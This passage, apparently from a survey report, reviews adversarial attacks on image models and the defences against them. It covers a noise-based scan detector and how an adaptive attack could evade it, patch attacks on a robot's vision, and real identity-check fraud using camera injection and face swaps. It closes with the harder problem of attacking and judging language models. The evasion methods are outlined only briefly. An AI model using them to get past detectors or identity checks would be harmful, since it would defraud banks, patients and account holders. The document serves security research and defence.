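*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a program that detects altered scans by adding noise. The program records the model's disease score, adds weak random noise to the scan and records the score again. It repeats this eight times and takes the median. Noise should barely affect the score of a genuine scan, but it can disrupt a carefully computed change and push the score back towards the original answer. The program flags a scan if its score moves by more than twice the standard deviation seen with genuine scans.

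The researchers tested three networks on chest X-rays, brain scans and retina photos, using four standard attacks. On average, the program caught 94.8% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract is the best result for any single combination of network, image type and attack, and the lowest is 81.7%.

The attacks were unusually easy to detect because each one stopped as soon as the model's answer changed. This left the altered image just past the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can change the answer back. A real attacker could keep altering the image until the model was confident in the wrong answer.

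Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska nevertheless list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. They argue that an attack that survives noise is difficult to make, but they did not try to make one. Expectation over transformation, the technique behind the printed turtle, is a standard way to build such an attack. The attacker would add random noise to many copies of the scan, average their gradients, and search for a change that keeps the wrong answer on nearly all of them. The search could also penalise any difference between the scores with and without noise.

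To support even a weaker claim, the researchers would have to run this attack with full knowledge of the network, the noise level and the threshold. They would have to use many steps and noise samples, try several budgets, and count how often the altered scan both changes the diagnosis and avoids a flag. Publishing the code would let other groups try to improve the attack. If they all failed, that would be good evidence that the detector is hard to beat, but not proof that no attack can work.

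That stronger claim needs a proof, and randomised smoothing can't provide a useful one with noise this weak. With a standard deviation of 0.03, even a 99.9% majority guarantees the prediction only within a radius of about 0.09. The study's per-pixel budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. If an attack changes every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by the full amount, the total change is between about 4 and 42 times that radius.

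The researchers accept that the method will be less effective against patches, though they expect people to notice a patch on a scan. False alarms are a more immediate problem. If one scan in 1,000 were altered, there would be about 32 false alarms for every attack caught, based on the average results. Images near the model's decision boundary are the most sensitive to noise, so the extra checks and delays would fall mostly on patients whose scans are already hard to interpret.

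### Protecting a robot's visual encoder

Xu and colleagues also tested a defence against the patches that made OpenVLA fail every task. They retrained only its visual encoder, *E*, and left the rest of the model unchanged. For each camera image *v* and patched version *v*′, the training minimises

0.5 × |*E*(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*)|² + 0.5 × |*E*(*v*′) − *E*₀(*v*)|²

where *E*₀ is the original encoder. The first half keeps the output for clean images the same, so that the language model can still use it. The second half teaches the encoder to produce nearly the same output when a patch is present. The program kept improving the patch during training and restarted it from random colours every 1,000 steps, so the encoder met many different patterns.

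The table shows the percentage of simulated tasks that OpenVLA failed, averaged over four task groups. The last two rows show attacks by Wang, Han and colleagues, which were not used to train the encoder.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random noise | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| Xu and colleagues' attack | 100.0 | 65.8 |
| Attack that pushes movements to an extreme | 97.4 | 78.3 |
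| Attack that reverses the direction of movement | 97.4 | 61.4 |

The retrained encoder almost eliminated the harm from random patches and only slightly reduced performance on clean images. The robot still failed most tasks when attacked with computed patches. Its failure rate under Xu and colleagues' own attack ranged from 39% on tasks about the positions of objects to 91% on long tasks.

These rates may also be too favourable. The researchers don't say in the main paper whether they computed new patches against the retrained encoder, as an informed attacker would. They tested the defence only in simulation and only on OpenVLA, which uses a single camera.

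Finding and removing the patch is another option, but it has to happen quickly. In tests by Wu, Guo and colleagues, a two-second delay made the robot fail most long tasks.

### Defences around the model

Defences outside the model can work without detecting how someone altered an image. For example, a deposit limit caps the loss from both pixel attacks and crude forgeries. In the earlier example, forged deposits of $2,000 each cost the bank $12,000 in total. Releasing only $500 of each deposit until the check clears would cut the immediate loss to $3,000, even if the model became no more accurate. But honest customers with large checks would have to wait for the rest of their money, and a forger may respond by submitting more checks.

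A second reading helps most when it can't fail for the same reason as the first. If an attack succeeds against each of two check-reading models 20% of the time and their errors are independent, it succeeds against both 4% of the time. If both models misread the same images, the rate stays at 20%. Balkanski and colleagues pushed two models towards the same wrong amount, so a third model reading the same pixels might add little. A business can instead send its bank a list of the checks it has written, and the bank can compare each deposit with that list, which an attacker can't change by altering the image.

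Human review works against small pixel changes because a person still reads the right amount on the check. But staff can miss altered checks if they see only those the software marks as uncertain, because the software can be confident in a wrong amount. A bank could also review every large deposit and a random sample of the rest. Staff time limits how many deposits it can review. If a detector wrongly flags 3% of 100,000 deposits a day, it creates 3,000 reviews, or 50 hours of work at a minute each.

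The table compares the main layers in each domain.

| Layer | What it stops or limits | What can still get through | Who bears false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payments** | | | |
| Adversarially trained reader or matcher | Many small changes of the kind used in training | Larger changes, masks and patterned glasses | Customers whose checks or faces the less accurate model misreads |
| Comparing figures with words | An error in one reading | The same error in both | Customers with unclear handwriting |
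| Deposit or payment limit | Large losses from any attack | Many small thefts | Customers with large genuine payments |
| Depth sensor and PIN | Flat photos, and impostors without the PIN | A shaped mask used with a stolen PIN | Customers whom the sensor rejects or who forget the PIN |
| **Medicine** | | | |
| Noise-based detector | Standard attacks that stop once the answer changes | Patches, and probably attacks designed to survive noise | Patients with borderline scans |
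| Signed image files | Changes made after capture | A patch on the lens, or a misleading genuine image | Patients whose scans come from places that don't sign them |
| Clinician who reads the scan first | Small changes that fool only the model | Convincing added or removed tumours, and fraud by the clinician | Radiologists, and patients recalled for more tests |
| **Robots and cars** | | | |
| Retrained visual encoder | Some patches | Most computed patches on long tasks | Users, through slightly more failed tasks |
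| Radar or lidar that must confirm an obstacle | Projected pedestrians | A real pedestrian whom the camera fails to detect | Road users, if the extra sensor misses a real obstacle |
| Speed, force and area limits | Hard blows and movements outside the work area | The wrong object, or a glass released too early | Operators, through slower work and needless stops |

A false alarm can be dangerous if the machine responds by stopping. A robot arm bolted to a bench can usually stop safely, unless it is holding something hot or supporting a person. A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind, so its designers can't make it stop for every suspicious image. Slowing down while the car checks other sensors and later frames reduces that danger, but leaves less distance to brake if the obstacle is real.

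## If criminals rarely use these methods, why study robustness?

Defences against adversarial inputs reduce accuracy and take computing power and staff time, so it matters how often attackers use the methods these defences are meant to stop. In the best-documented criminal cases, attackers used stolen photos, animated faces and blurred logos rather than computed changes to pixels.

### Looking for attacks outside the laboratory

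For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. In a 2023 talk about the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they could find no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

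They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to check screenshots for logos and login forms. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

The tricks on these 100 pages were simple, and some pages combined several. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. Phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades.

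This sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so the researchers would have missed any page that an attacker had altered well enough to get a confident "safe" result. They also acknowledge that they can't prove how an attacker made a page without asking the attacker. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that no attackers compute gradients.

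People who work with these systems do report attacks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that evasion and poisoning both occur in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the database search. Participants reported whether they had experienced a "circumvention" of an AI system, and a blurred logo could count as one. They were also volunteers, many recruited through online communities, so they may not represent the industry.

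A larger survey, reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), asked what outsiders could access. The 271 practitioners who responded worked with many kinds of AI. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% for attacks that don't require access to the model itself.

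Many systems also limit how many queries outsiders can submit. In the same survey, 36.5% of participants said outsiders could submit none, and only about 24% said outsiders could submit more than 1,000. The attack on commercial check software needed more than 10,000 queries for an average check.

### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

China's tax authority issues official invoices that help it track payments and detect tax evasion. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how a criminal group got past the face check on a government-run platform so that its shell company could issue false invoices. Prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had operated since 2018.

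The group bought high-definition photos and personal information on an online black market. An app turned each photo into a video in which the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth. The group then used a special phone with a hijacked camera. When the platform requested a live picture, the camera did not start and the platform received the prepared video. One suspect said the system then accepted that he was in front of the camera.

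The prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Some later accounts confuse this figure with the criminals' profit or the tax lost. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, described the case as an "adversarial attack" with losses of over $77 million. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the two people collected that sum and classifies the case as an "Adversarial Example".

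That classification is defensible if an adversarial example is any input designed to make a model err. But the reports don't describe anyone searching for pixel changes that exploit a weakness in the network. Whether criminals have used adversarial examples, and how often, therefore depends partly on the definition.

Yuan (2021), in *小心！有人破解“人脸识别”技术*, reports that the people who defeated the face check had also helped others do the same beyond tax, in apps for payments, security, government services and everyday purchases. They were convicted of violating citizens' personal information, and the prosecutors described breaking face recognition to commit further crimes as a new type of offence.

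The tools were cheap. *The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, listed black-market prices of $5 for an identity photo with good headshots, $300 for animation software with video lessons, and $250 for a modified phone. A beginner could therefore start for about $555 and attack each further victim for $5. The talk also mentions two young men who defeated a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. Someone who didn't want to learn the method could pay for the attack as a service, for 30 to 250 yuan (about $5 to $38), according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*.

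### A face swap on an ordinary phone

In December 2025, MITRE published an ATLAS case study of a similar attack on the identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency platforms use to open accounts. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that staff at the biometric firm iProov carried out this attack in a test environment. iProov has a commercial interest in showing that weaker identity checks fail.

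The team collected targets' identity details and pictures from online sources. They used a free program, Faceswap, to put a target's face on a live video of someone else, and streamed the result to a phone. An Android app then replaced the phone's camera feed with the stream. The liveness check did not flag the video, and the team completed the identity check under a false identity.

The Shanghai group had needed a special phone and a video prepared in advance, but iProov's team used a standard phone and swapped the face live. With a live swap, an attacker can perform whatever movement the system requires instead of relying on a video that already contains it.

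Neither attack needed optimised pixel changes, because the videos could already pass both the face matcher and the liveness check. The face in each video matched. Each video also showed movement, and had no traces of paper or a screen because nobody had held a picture in front of a lens. Even a matcher that no small pixel change could fool would have accepted both videos.

A better defence is to verify that the images come from a real camera. *安全摄像头的探索与实践* (Zhang Wu, 2024) presents work on secure cameras as a response to injected deepfake streams. The work is by IIFAA, an identity alliance co-founded by the payment company Ant Group. *Virtual camera detection* instead trains a model to recognise when software is imitating a camera, though an attacker might try to fool that model too.

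Other recent records also concern fake faces. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS cases, lists ProKYC, a tool that produces false identity documents and matching selfie videos. Researchers found it on sale to criminals in October 2024. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals combining face swaps with camera injection. The OECD's *AI Misuse Leads to Biometric Data Leaks and Identity Fraud in China* (2026) records an April 2026 report of face swaps and cloned voices used for fraud.

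ATLAS includes an adversarial machine learning attack on a commercial face identification service. MITRE's own testers carried it out, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. These records are far from complete, so they can't rule out a similar attack by criminals.

### The case against studying tiny changes

The critics' main argument is that a real attacker almost never has to keep a change to an image invisible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what they have to preserve and looked for a realistic example of each type.

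| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The image must look identical to a given original | None found |
| The content must survive, but changes can be obvious | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned person in disguise walking past guards |
| The input must contain a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

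Most research on defences at the time assumed the limit in the first row, or something close to it, with an attacker who received a random image and could change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service for which this assumption was realistic.

If an invisible change to a check makes software read a larger amount than the one written, a bank employee who looks at the image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment. Keeping the change invisible therefore helps the bank. A traditional forgery may go undetected longer because it shows the false amount to both the software and the employee.

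In response to the stop-sign attack, they argued that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs also fall over in the wind.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defense against tiny changes can offer little protection against an attacker who makes larger ones. They tested the best-defended digit reader of the time, which had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. When they changed only the background and left the digit clearly readable, the reader's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random position and angle also caused errors, typically after only six tries.

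An attacker may be able to succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model misreads one. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images makes this easier.

Later scenarios weaken the argument only a little. The best candidate for an attack that benefits from tiny changes is the insurance fraud that Finlayson and colleagues imagined, in which a doctor alters a patient's own image. Small changes are convenient for this fraud but not strictly necessary, because the insurer never sees the original and the altered image only has to look genuine.

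Another objection is the cost to attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as arguing that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without an obvious common trace, not computing an adversarial example. Criminals with cheaper methods that work have little reason to build such a tool.

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and submitted its last entry on day 42, while a contestant working alone used 608 and finished on day 12. A criminal might well prefer the second result, since time costs money and the extra queries may be free.

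*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Comissoneru, Swann and Xia, 2020) reports that most of the 28 organisations it studied lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. *Ares* (2022) attributes this lack of preparation partly to researchers, whose usual assumptions about attackers it calls "unmotivating" to practitioners.

### Reasons to study robustness anyway

An organisation without tools to detect these attacks would report few of them even if they were common. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that a defender often can't tell whether a model has received an unfamiliar input or is under attack. A bank that finds a misread check may correct the amount and record an ordinary error. Nobody would examine the pixels, and the case would never reach an incident database. The low count of reported attacks is therefore less reassuring,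 but the difficulty of detecting attacks is not evidence that hidden ones are happening.

Automation could also change which attacks are worth a criminal's time. MITRE's *Generate Deepfakes* notes that generative AI reduces the skill and effort needed to make fake media and lets attackers target more people. AI that writes software could similarly make it easier to build the tools that Berlin described. Companies are also removing people from some decisions, and the argument that a bank employee would notice a misread check is weaker if no employee looks at the check.

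However, automation makes the simple attacks cheaper too, as ProKYC shows. Criminals will probably turn to computed changes only where other methods stop working. For example, if secure cameras let a bank reliably reject injected video, a thief would have to show something to a real lens, and a mask or a pattern designed to fool the model would become more valuable.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat robustness as a measure of progress separate from accuracy, which makes it worth studying even without a criminal threat. They argue that attacks reveal a large difference between how people and machines make decisions. A model may outperform people on ordinary images, yet small changes can reduce it to guessing while even an untrained person still gets the answer right.

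Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled photos supports this view. A hospital would want to know whether its diagnostic model relies on patterns that no person notices, because these might change with a new scanner. But an attack does not measure that danger directly, and the tests with artificial fog showed that a network that resists attacks may still handle ordinary changes badly.

Images are also convenient for studying a more general problem. Someone who learns what a spam filter or a human guard looks for can deceive either one. Gilmer and colleagues compare adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. With images, researchers can state exactly what an attacker may change and count the errors automatically.

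Goodfellow and colleagues had intended small pixel changes as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 none had. The best defences trained models on the same kind of change used in the test, and those models failed against other kinds. Goodfellow co-wrote Gilmer's paper but disagreed with part of it. He argued that research on small changes can be useful basic science, and that ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to security. It matters more whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models.

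He also proposed choosing defences by their break-even point, as in the earlier calculation for CIFAR-10 models. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers of the assumed type.

### How the three domains changed the research

Researchers working on practical systems had to drop some convenient assumptions, such as the idea that an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Check software works with pure black-and-white images, so Balkanski and colleagues had to develop an attack, and a related proof, based on flipping individual pixels.

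Remote identity checks shifted attention from the face matcher to how the image reaches it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examines apps in which the phone takes the pictures and a server verifies them. An attacker who controls the phone controls half of such a system, however good the server's matcher is.

Attackers can also target the software between the camera and the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the step that shrinks an image before it reaches the model. The attacker prepares a large picture that turns into a different one when the software resizes it. The model correctly labels the resized picture, which is not the one a person saw, so testing the model alone would reveal no error.

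In medicine, researchers began to ask who profits from a wrong answer and whether a clinician would catch it. Mirsky and colleagues altered the tumours shown in scans to deceive radiologists as well as the model. Finlayson and colleagues examined the rules for paying claims, which determine whether anyone can profit from a misclassified image.

Research on robots and cars had to consider whether an attack still works during movement. Lu and colleagues doubted that attacks using printed stop signs would. Athalye and colleagues later introduced a method of designing attacks by averaging over many views, and subsequent experiments followed a robot or car through a whole task. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that some cars keep detected signs in memory, which tests on separate images could not have shown. Nassi and colleagues' phantom tests shifted researchers' attention from the detector to the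 car's braking policy.

The change was far from complete when Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Images were the test data in 63% of the papers, but only 20% included experiments on real systems. More than a quarter did not mention costs.

### Are the problems getting harder?

Defending against small changes to images may prove to be the easy case. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that researchers have since moved to language models, where problems are harder to define and solve, and success is harder to measure. Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to break many of the image defences described earlier.

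An image test can have precise rules. For example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the tester counts the wrong labels. With a language model, the goal may be to make it produce "harmful" text, which has no exact definition. The attacker can also write anything, so there is no natural limit on how much the input can change.

Finding the strongest attack is also harder with text than with images. An attacker can use the gradient to adjust a pixel slightly, but can't change a word by a small amount. When Rando and colleagues wrote, people still found better attacks by hand than programs did, though more capable AI agents may since have narrowed that gap. The gap matters for defenders because adversarial training needs a program that can produce strong attacks automatically.

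It is also hard to measure reliably how well attacks work. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and that model can be wrong or be fooled itself. Companies update their models without announcing every change, so a later team may be testing a different system under the same name.

Rando and colleagues discuss language models, but models that accept images have some of the same problems. In the two 2026 studies of altered pictures described earlier, the teams had to set a threshold for how closely a model's description must match the attacker's target, and they chose different ones. If they had been attacking a digit reader, both teams could have counted the digits it misread.

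The paper also presents opposing views. Researchers may be making slow progress because they have taken on realistic attackers instead of artificial ones. It might also be easier to stop a model from giving certain instructions than to make it label every image correctly. Newer models are often harder to attack, and filters around them can reduce harm. Rando and colleagues accept that typical attacks may now fail more often, but see little improvement against the strongest ones.

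They still accept two reasons for studying robustness, to reveal a practical danger or to explain how models fail, and ask researchers to state which one applies. An experiment on check fraud would then have to show that a forger could carry out the attack and profit from it. A study of tiny pixel changes would not need a plausible criminal, but it would need a precisely defined problem and a result other researchers can test.
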